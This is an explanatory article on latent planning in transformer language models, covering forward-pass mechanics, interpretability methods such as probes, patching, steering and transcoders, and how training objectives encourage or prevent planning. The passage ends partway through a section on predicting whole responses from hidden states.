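# Planning inside transformer forward passes, and its relation to gradient-based learning

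## What a forward pass computes and what would count as planning

Latent planning is planning that a language model carries out in its internal numerical state, without writing the plan into its text. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that learns by predicting the next token in very large collections of text. Some of these models nonetheless represent a later word before they reach it, and that representation influences the words in between. For example, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a rhyme word before starting the line that ends with it.

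Separate research shows that parts of a transformer can carry out gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, on examples in a prompt. This resembles planning in that a network with fixed weights computes towards a target. Whether the two are the same process depends on what exactly the network computes and how strictly one defines planning.

### One run of the network

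A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts a running sum at the token's position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and that output stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. The hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after a given layer.

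Each layer makes two additions. If x is the vector at one position, the layer computes

u = x + Attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

where MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every position a head computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Then it mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current position's stream. Queries and keys thus settle where a head reads from, while values settle what it copies, and researchers can study the two separately.

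After the last layer (GPT-3 has 96), a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### What later passes can read

The model reads the whole prompt in a single pass, then runs one further pass for each token it generates. *DropKV* (2026), a paper on reducing memory use, describes how the model stores the keys and values of every position in a cache, and how each new pass computes only those of the newest token and appends them. Earlier entries never change, so later passes can read or override a plan stored at one position but cannot rewrite it.

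As the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, a layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by that same depth. The more refined the information a layer receives, the fewer layers remain to process it. This restriction lets the network process all positions of a training text at once, layer by layer, and still perform the same computation as it does when generating. It seems unnecessary during generation itself, when text is produced word by word and the refined results from earlier positions are already in memory.

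*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels that carry information between positions. Attention carries full vectors from earlier positions to later ones, but only into higher layers. Only the generated token carries information from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next, and it holds at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. This restriction can cause errors. Tirosh and colleagues cite work by Biran and colleagues (2024) on two-step factual questions, where the model sometimes computes the intermediate answer in too late a layer to use it. Feeding that late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

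These channels allow two processes that are both called planning in a forward pass. A model may form a representation of a later word and use it to pick the very next token, within one pass at one position. Or it may form the representation at one position, such as the end of a line of verse, and leave it in the cache, where later passes read it. It is also possible that every pass works out the same target afresh from the prompt, which can produce the same text as either kind of planning.

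Depth also limits what a forward pass can compute, because one pass can run only as many sequential steps as the network has layers. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to compute the result of a chain of permutations. Even with eight times the usual training, the models solved chains of up to six steps and did no better than chance on chains of twelve or more. A network of the same depth solved every length it had trained on, up to sixteen, when it passed its output distribution from each position to the next, which let it keep computing along the sequence. Planning that needs many dependent steps must either fit within the available layers or be spread over several passes.

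### Gradients, and three questions to keep apart

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. The gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each weight, that measure how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.

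For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input x by a weight a to get a hidden value h, then multiply h by a weight b to get its output y. With a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, the forward pass gives h = 2 and y = 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16.

Backpropagation then goes through the same steps in reverse, using the chain rule. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 per unit of y. Since y is b times h, the rate per unit of b is −8 × 2 = −16, and the rate per unit of h is −8 × 3 = −24. Since h is a times x, the rate per unit of a is −24 × 1 = −24. The gradient for (a, b) is (−24, −16).

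Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its derivative. With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 2.24 and b becomes 3.16. The output rises to about 7.08 and the loss falls from 16 to about 8.5. Training repeats this many times, over many examples.

If the steps shrink towards zero while their number grows, the path of the weights w approaches a smooth curve that obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Mathematicians call this gradient flow. Machine-learning engineers often use the same words to mean the passage of derivatives back through a network during training, as Tirosh and colleagues do when they describe a model in which "gradients flow across steps". The mathematical sense is the one comparable to a forward pass, because layers also change a vector by a series of additions.

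Three questions about gradients and planning are easy to run together:

- How do training gradients produce planning? The loss at a late token depends, through attention, on hidden states at earlier positions, so derivatives reach those positions as well. They can reward pre-caching, that is, computing something early because later positions will need it.
- Does a forward pass imitate gradient descent? When a trained model generates text, nobody computes a loss and no weight moves. The layers might still perform arithmetic equivalent to descent steps on some internal quantity.
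- Is working back from a goal like backpropagation? A model that starts from a rhyme and finds words to lead up to it goes from end to means. Backpropagation also starts at the end, but what it carries backward is derivatives.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Gradient descent is used to train both models that plan and models that do not, so its use in training is not evidence that it also runs inside the forward pass.

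Researchers add to the confusion by using backpropagation to measure what happens in a forward pass. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a technique that takes the derivative of the network's final hidden states, at the current position and all later ones, with respect to a hidden state in a middle layer, and averages it over a thousand prompts. This yields a list of words that the middle state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The experimenter runs the backpropagation to study the model and it is not part of the model's forward pass.

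### From predictable to planned

The weakest claim in this field is that one can decode a future token from a present hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a simple example to show why this isn't enough to count as planning. Suppose a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier trained on its hidden states could probably predict many of the later numbers, but at each step the model needs only the last number and the rule of adding two. One can predict 12 from the hidden state at 6, even though that state contains nothing about 12 that influences what the model does next. Future tokens would be even easier to predict if the model always repeated the same token.

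A stronger claim, called forward planning, is that the model represents the later token and that this representation causes the token to appear. Hanna and Ameisen's example is the input "The capital of Texas", which a model continues with "is Austin". The model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop the model from producing "Austin" two tokens later. The model would still produce "is", because predicting that word doesn't require knowing which city is the capital.

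Backward planning requires that the representation also influence the tokens that come before the planned one. For example, a model might continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represents "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term latent planning for models that meet both conditions. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but introduces causation at a different point.

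| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forward planning | A representation causes the model to output a specific token or concept, at least one token beyond the next | Earlier positions hold representations that encode properties of later goal tokens |
| Backward planning | The same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses the token or concept | The model uses those representations to generate the tokens before the goal |
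| When planning has occurred | Only when both causal conditions hold | Planning is "successful" when the representations causally affect the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal likelier |

Maar and colleagues define forward planning so that a model could qualify merely by encoding something about a later token, which is close to bare decodability. They require a causal effect only for "successful" forward planning. They also allow the goal to be a property, such as ending in "-ight", whereas Hanna and Ameisen refer to a specific token or concept. In practice the two groups look for much the same evidence. The causal version of forward planning is more useful because it excludes the even-numbers example.

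Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call the alternative to planning "improvisation", which means choosing each token as it comes. An improvising model can still rhyme by picking a suitable word when it reaches the end of the line, so we can't tell from a good couplet alone whether the model planned.

Search requires more than backward planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) defines search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A model can choose "an" to fit a planned "accountant" without considering any other profession, so backward planning does not imply search. Some of the better evidence for search comes from outside language models. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes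 an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and appears to build its plans by extending them step by step from the boxes towards their targets. The agent's good play alone would not have established search because, as Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice*, an agent can choose well using values it has already learned for its options, without simulating any future at the moment of choice.

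### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant vector and converts the result into probabilities. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained such probes on 1,000 rhyming couplets and tested them on 200 others to see whether the hidden state at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text, where predictions of the token eight places ahead were no better than guesses from word frequency. The couplet probes did far better, which shows that the hidden state contains readable information about the rhyme word. But the model may not use that information, which could be present only because the line break attends strongly to the previous word. The probe may also have computed the answer itself. Sion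 encountered this problem when trying to decode the paths that a model had *not* chosen, because a probe that could identify the chosen option could find the other by elimination. With elimination ruled out, accuracy was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say with different rhymes, copies the hidden state at one position and layer from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the output now follows the second prompt's rhyme, that state carried information the model relies on. Repeating the test across layers and positions can map the planning site. Ma and Rui found the probes' signal at the line break in the largest models of three families, but patching there had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. A whole hidden state carries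 everything that differs between the two prompts, so a strong effect does not show that the plan caused it. A patch can also be too small to reveal an effect. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, but replacing five together recovered about three quarters of the full effect.

Steering changes a hidden state by a chosen amount in a chosen direction. Maar and colleagues average the hidden states over 85 lines that end in one rhyme, subtract the average for another rhyme, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it to the model's state at a single token. Since they change no other position, a different rhyme many tokens later must result from that change. A shift in the intermediate words is evidence of backward planning. These effects show that later passes can respond to rhyme information at that position. They are weaker evidence that the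 model puts a plan there without steering, because the added vector may push the network into a state it would seldom reach otherwise. Maar and colleagues also report the layer and position where steering works best, which is reasonable for finding an effect but doesn't reliably show how typical it is.

Researchers use transcoder circuits to study the mechanism itself. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using many features, nearly all of which are zero on any given input. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) turns the active features into a graph. It holds the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, and weights each link by the size of that effect. Such a graph can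 show an "accountant" feature feeding a "say *an*" feature, a level of detail that the other methods do not offer.

The graph describes an imperfect substitute for the model, though. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder gave the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. Correcting the remaining error makes the two agree on the prompt under study, but they may still reach the same output through different computations. Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it also doesn't explain why a head read from one place and not another, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph traces "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns through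 features. Because of these limits, a circuit is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening in the real model. Hanna and Ameisen set planning features to zero, or to five times their usual strength, and did the same to random features for comparison. Zeroing random features sometimes hurt the model's performance too, but amplifying them never improved it, whereas amplifying planning features did.

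Negative results need careful interpretation, because one method can fail where another succeeds. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to redirect rhymes in the small model Gemma 2 2B using six methods that work directly on the residual stream, including patching and steering. All six failed, although the same steering recipe changed a factual answer from Paris to Berlin with a probability of 39%. Steering with transcoder features then succeeded in the same model. The six failures alone would have suggested that there was nothing to find. Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report that ordinary steering does redirect rhymes across 23 open models, including members of the Gemma 2 family.

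## How training on later tokens shapes earlier computation

In next-token training, the loss at a late token sends derivatives back through attention to earlier positions. Training can therefore reward computation at an earlier position that helps predict later tokens, even though that position's own prediction is scored only on the token that follows it.

### Gradients that reach earlier positions

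Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use a simple device to separate this effect from the rest of learning. A transformer applies the same weights θ at every position, but one can pretend that each position i has its own copy, θᵢ. Let ℓⱼ be the expected loss at position j. This loss depends on the copies at positions 1 to j, since position j can read from all of them. The gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

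∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, where j runs over position i and all later positions

A text of three tokens has six such terms. In three of them, i equals j, and the term measures how the computation at a position affects the prediction at that position. The other three carry the loss at a later position back to the computation at an earlier one, connecting position 1 to the losses at 2 and 3, and position 2 to the loss at 3. These three lie off the diagonal if we write the terms as a matrix.

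These off-diagonal terms can reward pre-caching even when the early computation doesn't help the present prediction. For instance, a model might compute a product while still writing "The answer is". Wu and colleagues contrast this with breadcrumbs, which are features that help later positions only because they already helped the present one. Recognising that a text is in French helps predict the next word and every word after it, so that information would be available to later positions even if training had never rewarded the model for storing it for them.

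Pre-caching may make a model less accurate on the next token. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), the pseudonymous writer janus predicted that models would give up some of this accuracy to predict later tokens better, especially when the next token is easy. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrated this with a toy model in which one component's output feeds two predictions. If that component has limited capacity, training will sometimes worsen one prediction to improve the other.

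### Training without those gradients

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues use what they call myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal terms. The model still reads the hidden states of earlier positions, but training no longer adjusts those states to reduce the loss at later positions. The model can still use breadcrumbs, but training does not encourage pre-caching.

The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss an unrestricted model can reach. If the gap is small, good predictions don't require pre-caching, but a particular model may still do a lot of it. Wu and colleagues therefore also define the local myopia bonus. They keep an existing model's hidden states at earlier positions and measure how much a fresh set of weights, devoted entirely to the present token, could lower the loss. A large bonus would mean that the existing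 model gives up a lot of present accuracy to prepare for future tokens. In practice, both quantities are estimated from training runs. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches a truly myopic model only under conditions such as strong convexity, which deep networks do not meet.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" first tests a task built to require pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is xₙ if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. A two-layer transformer can solve this easily if every position computes sin(10x) for its own number in the first layer, so that a later position only has to add ten of these values in the second. Otherwise, the later position must compute all ten sines at once.

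With p = 0.3, ordinary training reached a normalized loss of 0.0030, and myopic training reached 1.03. A model that always outputs zero would get 1.26. The ordinary model pre-cached even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Linear probes also recovered each position's own sine from the first layer's hidden state, but the earlier positions' sines only from the second. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship to x. This evidence for pre-caching is about as clear as it could be, but the task gave the model no good alternative to pre-caching.

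In ordinary text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. In another model, they set the keys and values from earlier positions to zero, so that it had to predict each token from only the one before, and the loss was 5.33. Reading earlier positions therefore reduced the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that reduction. The local myopia bonus was 0.02, so the trade-off that janus predicted was tiny in this model.

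The gap between ordinary and myopic training seemed to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on another 10 million short sequences, and the gap widened from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. However, all of these models had already gone through ordinary training. The larger ones may have had more pre-caching to unlearn, and a single pass over the new data may not have given them time to find other solutions. The models in these experiments are also very small by the standards of 2026, and passages of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation.

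### Shared weights and a larger gap

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the myopic training experiment on short children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Although their models had only four layers, this gap of 0.76 is over six times the one in GPT-2, which is evidence against a simple rule that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

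Part of the difference may come from how the two groups block gradients. Wu and colleagues cut the connection at the earlier hidden state, so the present loss can still train the weights that turn this state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues cut it after the keys and values, so the present loss can't train those weights through the keys and values at earlier positions. Their myopic models therefore lose more than the ability to pre-cache. The texts, model sizes and training lengths also differ, so neither number is a general estimate of how much pre-caching language requires.

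Rofin and colleagues identify another way, which they call circuit sharing, for a model to acquire features that don't help its next prediction. All positions share the same weights, so a circuit that training builds because it is useful at one position will run at other positions too. For any hidden state, they split the training gradient into a direct part that passes through the state to the next prediction, a pre-cached part that passes through it to later predictions, and a shared part that doesn't pass through it at all.

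They then trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and studied how it learned to represent the pieces on the board. For pieces that don't affect which moves are legal next, the direct part of the gradient had no detectable influence, but the pre-cached and shared parts did, and the shared part seems to have contributed more. A model can thus represent something that only matters later, even without a training signal for it at that position.

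Rofin and colleagues studied over 14,000 features in the model Gemma 2 2B. They removed each feature at one position and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked how much the maps relied on each feature. The maps relied *less* on features that mainly affected later predictions. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that future tokens can be decoded because of breadcrumbs, not planning.

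This is good evidence about the average feature in ordinary text, but breadcrumbs and planning don't exclude each other. A model that represents "accountant" before writing "an" benefits immediately, since the noun determines the article. That representation could be a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition, and it is part of backward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's. Next-token training can therefore reward backward planning through the diagonal terms alone whenever a later word helps to predict the present one, so a small myopia gap isn't evidence against this kind of planning.

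### When the correct answer removes the need to plan

Next-token training can also discourage planning. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this method, called teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to plan. A more common objection to next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. A model that fails this way might still have learned a good plan that it doesn't carry out, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a case where the model never learns the plan.

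Their example is the path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead out from one starting node. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one arm and a shuffled list of all the connections, and must write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 5 and the arms are 4→7→2→9 and 4→1→8→5. The right answer is 4, 1, 8, 5. Working forward from 4, the model has to choose between 7 and 1, but neither connection shows which arm ends at 5. Working backward from 5 is easy, since only 8 leads to 5, only 1 leads to 8 and only 4 leads to 1.

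Under teacher forcing, the model sees 4, 1 when it has to predict 8, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 1 and copy the other end. It can get 5 from 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The cheat works for every node on the path except the one right after the start, which is the only one that requires looking ahead.

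Once the trick has raised the probability of the correct token to 0.999, the losses at 8 and 5 send almost no gradient to earlier positions through the off-diagonal terms. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so at p = 0.999 it is only −0.001.

The model must then learn to trace the whole arm from its errors on a single token. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is extremely hard, because a procedure with one wrong step usually gives a wrong answer and earns no partial credit. If a model had ten possible operations for each of five steps, it would have to find one combination among 100,000. This argument assumes that learning amounts to searching through such combinations. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives a different reason to think the task is hard by linking it to parity (deciding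 whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones), which is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent.

The experiments went as predicted. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2, and the non-transformer network Mamba on 200,000 graphs each. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they were right only about one time in d, where d is the number of arms. When given a random first node, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models that learned to write the path in reverse did far better. Some models also succeeded on easier graphs when dummy tokens replaced the correct answer in the input. These models learned the last nodes of the path first.

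### How general the failure is

Later work shows that the failure depends heavily on details of the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails even on nine-node graphs and with unlimited new examples, but found several small changes that let ordinary transformers learn the task with teacher forcing. These included hiding some of the correct answer tokens, varying the length of the arms, and picking the goal from anywhere along an arm instead of always using its end.

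The last two changes leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat can't fully explain why models fail. Frydenlund argues that models need easier versions of the same problem to build on. A goal two steps away teaches part of the procedure for a goal five steps away, but the original task includes only full-length problems. In another experiment, he asked models to pair each arm's first node with its last before answering. They could list the nodes but rarely learned to match them, although this involves no choice between arms. He concludes that the task is hard because models must reconstruct an arm, not because they must plan. This distinction is partly verbal, since working back from the goal consists of reconstructing the arm. He also concludes that the path-star graph is a poor benchmark for planning in general. All of his fixes stopped working as the graphs grew, so his results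 show that models can learn the task through next-token training, but not that they do so reliably.

Other changes to the training signal also help. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard transformers can learn the task perfectly if they must predict the list of connections as well as the answer, but they need a great many examples and sometimes still fail. Models that can fill in an answer in any order avoid the problem more naturally. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a successful run filled in the path from right to left, while a failed one guessed from left to right.

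In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise the connections of one huge path-star graph in its weights, instead of listing a new graph in each prompt. Next-token training then succeeded, including on arms whose full path the model had never seen. The model had arranged its internal vectors for the nodes so that their similarity reflected distance in the graph, so picking the first node takes one comparison instead of a long chain of steps. Someone who infers planning from behaviour could therefore conclude that the model traced a path to reach its answer, when training had already encoded most of the necessary information in those vectors.

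Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested, but did not test, that the same failure might affect storytelling. A novel may open with a conflict, continue with a backstory and end with a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author has to decide on the backstory first, but a model under teacher forcing can learn to write the resolution from the text before it, and may never learn how to set up the resolution. Frydenlund considers the extension to complex tasks unfounded because small changes can easily make the path-star task learnable. Natural text also contains many short dependencies, which may provide the easier versions of the problem that the path-star task lacks.

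### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction encourages preparation more directly by training a model to predict several future tokens from the same position. The model has k output heads, which predict the next token, the one after it and so on, and the loss is the average over all heads. The loss for a later token therefore directly trains the computation at the earlier position, which has to predict that token without access to the correct tokens in between. The model can still generate one token at a time with its first head.

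In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared next-token and multi-token training on path-star graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance. Predicting one extra token raised this to 100% with 500,000 examples. Multi-token training might have helped only because it stopped the Clever Hans cheat from working, so they also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the cheat is never available. Next-token models began to learn these, but multi-token models still did better in most settings.

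The benefits varied on less artificial problems. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token training. On Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Huang and colleagues then worked out what a simplified two-layer transformer learns. In one of their examples, the input is 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight numbers are the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the last two are the goal 0 and the start 3. The model must output 6, the node between them. In the first layer, the final position attends to the position just before it and copies the goal, 0. The 0 in the connection 6→0 copies the 6 before it in the same way. In the second layer, the final position attends to the 0 in that connection because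 it matches the goal, and copies the 6 stored there, which is one step back from the goal.

The same network could also run this circuit after next-token training, but Huang and colleagues prove that, in their setup, such training pushes the weights away from it. At the start of training, the second layer averages over all positions. The right answer, 6, appears somewhere in the list but never in the second-to-last position, which always holds the goal. The gradient therefore trains the first layer to attend to any position except the goal's. With two-token prediction, the second head must output the token after next, which is the goal. Its gradient reaches the first layer without passing through the untrained second layer, and trains the first layer to attend to the position just before. After that, the second layer only has to learn to match nodes.

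The proof covers a very small case, with two arms of three nodes. It fixes some weights in advance, trains the layers one after the other and always places the goal just before the start. The task is also easier because the second token to predict is the goal, which the model can copy from the prompt. With longer arms, a two-token model would have to predict a node in the middle. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer with five arms of five nodes, so the mechanism isn't limited to the simplified model. Working backward also doesn't require multi-token training, since transformers can learn to climb a tree from goal to root with next-token prediction. The proof describes training as gradient flow on the weights, but the finished circuit only matches and copies, and doesn't compute gradients itself.

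Multi-token training can also reduce next-token accuracy. *LightMTP* (2026) measures how much of that accuracy a model loses for each gain in predicting later tokens. At the size it tested, improving predictions of later tokens eventually made next-token predictions worse, and some existing methods lost a hundred times more accuracy per gain than its best variant. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found that predicting extra tokens hurt next-token prediction, and that multi-token models failed on some path-star graphs. Its own method, which trains the model to predict its next hidden state, solved nearly all of the graphs. Next-token training still leads to some preparation for later tokens, since *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found information about them in both next-token and multi-token models on path-finding tasks.

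### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer and receives a reward for it. In next-token training the text is fixed, so the model's predictions never affect what comes next. In reinforcement learning the model continues from the tokens it has already chosen, so training can favour early tokens because they lead to a better ending. This rewards setting up a later success, which is close to the everyday meaning of planning.

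It doesn't follow that reinforcement learning solves the path-star problem. The basic form of the method raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward:

gradient = average of (reward × gradient of the answer's log-probability)

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, only right answers contribute a gradient, and it is the same gradient that next-token training on those answers would give. A model that follows arms correctly but guesses the first node would be right one time in d. Training on those successes would again leave the first node as the only hard token, with the same all-or-nothing learning problem.

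Reinforcement learning can help more when the model can write down intermediate steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity with training data that mix short answers and long ones that spell out the steps. It shows that the first round of a simple reinforcement method is equivalent to next-token training on the same mixture in different proportions. If long answers are right more often, their share grows, and the model gets more practice at steps it can learn. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) rewards only the final token on a task of following a chain of connections to its end, and proves that this can teach a transformer to reason, but only with the right training data.

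It is unclear whether reinforcement learning also increases latent planning. The probability of a later token still depends on earlier hidden states, so rewards can reinforce pre-caching through the same off-diagonal paths. But a model that can write out its plan does not have to hold as much of it in hidden states, and training may favour written plans because they are easier to learn. The balance between latent and written planning probably depends on how much the model can write before answering.

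## What can be read about future text from hidden states

Training can leave information about later tokens in a model's hidden states, and researchers have tried to read it out. They record the hidden state at some point in a text, let the model continue, and train a decoder to predict something about the continuation from the recorded state. The targets range from the token after next to the length of a whole answer.

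### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines how much information about the coming text a single hidden state contains in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the paper examines whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York".

Pal and colleagues' simplest decoder is a linear map that predicts the model's final-layer state a few tokens later from the current hidden state. Their other decoders copy the hidden state into a second run of the same model, on an unrelated prompt, and check whether that run produces the original continuation. The prompt is either a generic phrase or ten artificial input vectors that they optimised for this purpose.

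| Decoder | Token after next | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, generic prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, optimised prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A baseline that predicts from the frequencies of token pairs was right 20.1% of the time for the token after next. With the optimised prompt, accuracy barely falls with distance. However, the transplant decoders also receive the real tokens in between, such as "New York" when predicting "City", so this accuracy doesn't show that the state contains the fourth token as clearly as the second. The linear map doesn't receive those tokens, and its accuracy falls by almost half.

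Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. When the model was over 90% confident of its next token, the optimised prompt recovered the token after it 95% of the time, compared with 26% when confidence was below 30%. Much of this information could be breadcrumbs, since representing New York helps a model predict "New".

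Ma and Rui's control experiment tested probes on ordinary text at longer distances. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than word frequencies in any layer of any of the three models.

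The test set had about 21,000 positions, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a sizeable effect. A decoder with more training data might still find information about later tokens, and a probe for exact tokens can miss a general idea of what comes next. But the result makes it unlikely that models routinely store the wording of ordinary text eight tokens ahead in an easily readable form. It also means the much better predictions on rhyming couplets need an explanation specific to rhyme.

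### The coming paragraph

A hidden state could contain the topic of the coming text without its wording. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for such information at the break between paragraphs in texts written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One decoder copies the hidden states of all layers at the break into a new run with an otherwise empty context, from which the model generates text. The other is a linear map from those states to a vector that a separate model, SONAR, turns into text.

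The cosine similarity of text embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts, measured how close the decoded paragraphs were to the real ones. The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for writing from an empty context and 0.50 for writing with the first five tokens of the real paragraph. By this measure, the state at the break is about as informative as the first five tokens. A language model rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as at least in a related field, but only 3% as sharing more than basic details with the original. For the transplant, these figures were 43% and 15%.

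None of the partial-information baselines had access to the earlier paragraphs. Any paragraph in an essay about volcanoes would resemble the next one in topic, so the 76% may mostly reflect the subject of the whole text.

Another experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues avoids this problem. They had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics that they had chosen in advance, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They then applied the transplant decoder to single tokens around the paragraph break and measured how similar its output was to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Since the topics were already chosen, the model only had to retrieve the second one, and it seems to have done so when the first paragraph ended. This is some evidence against the model carrying a plan for later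 text while it writes about something else.

### The whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict properties of an entire response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They tested chat and base versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes and reported results for the best model layer and probe size.

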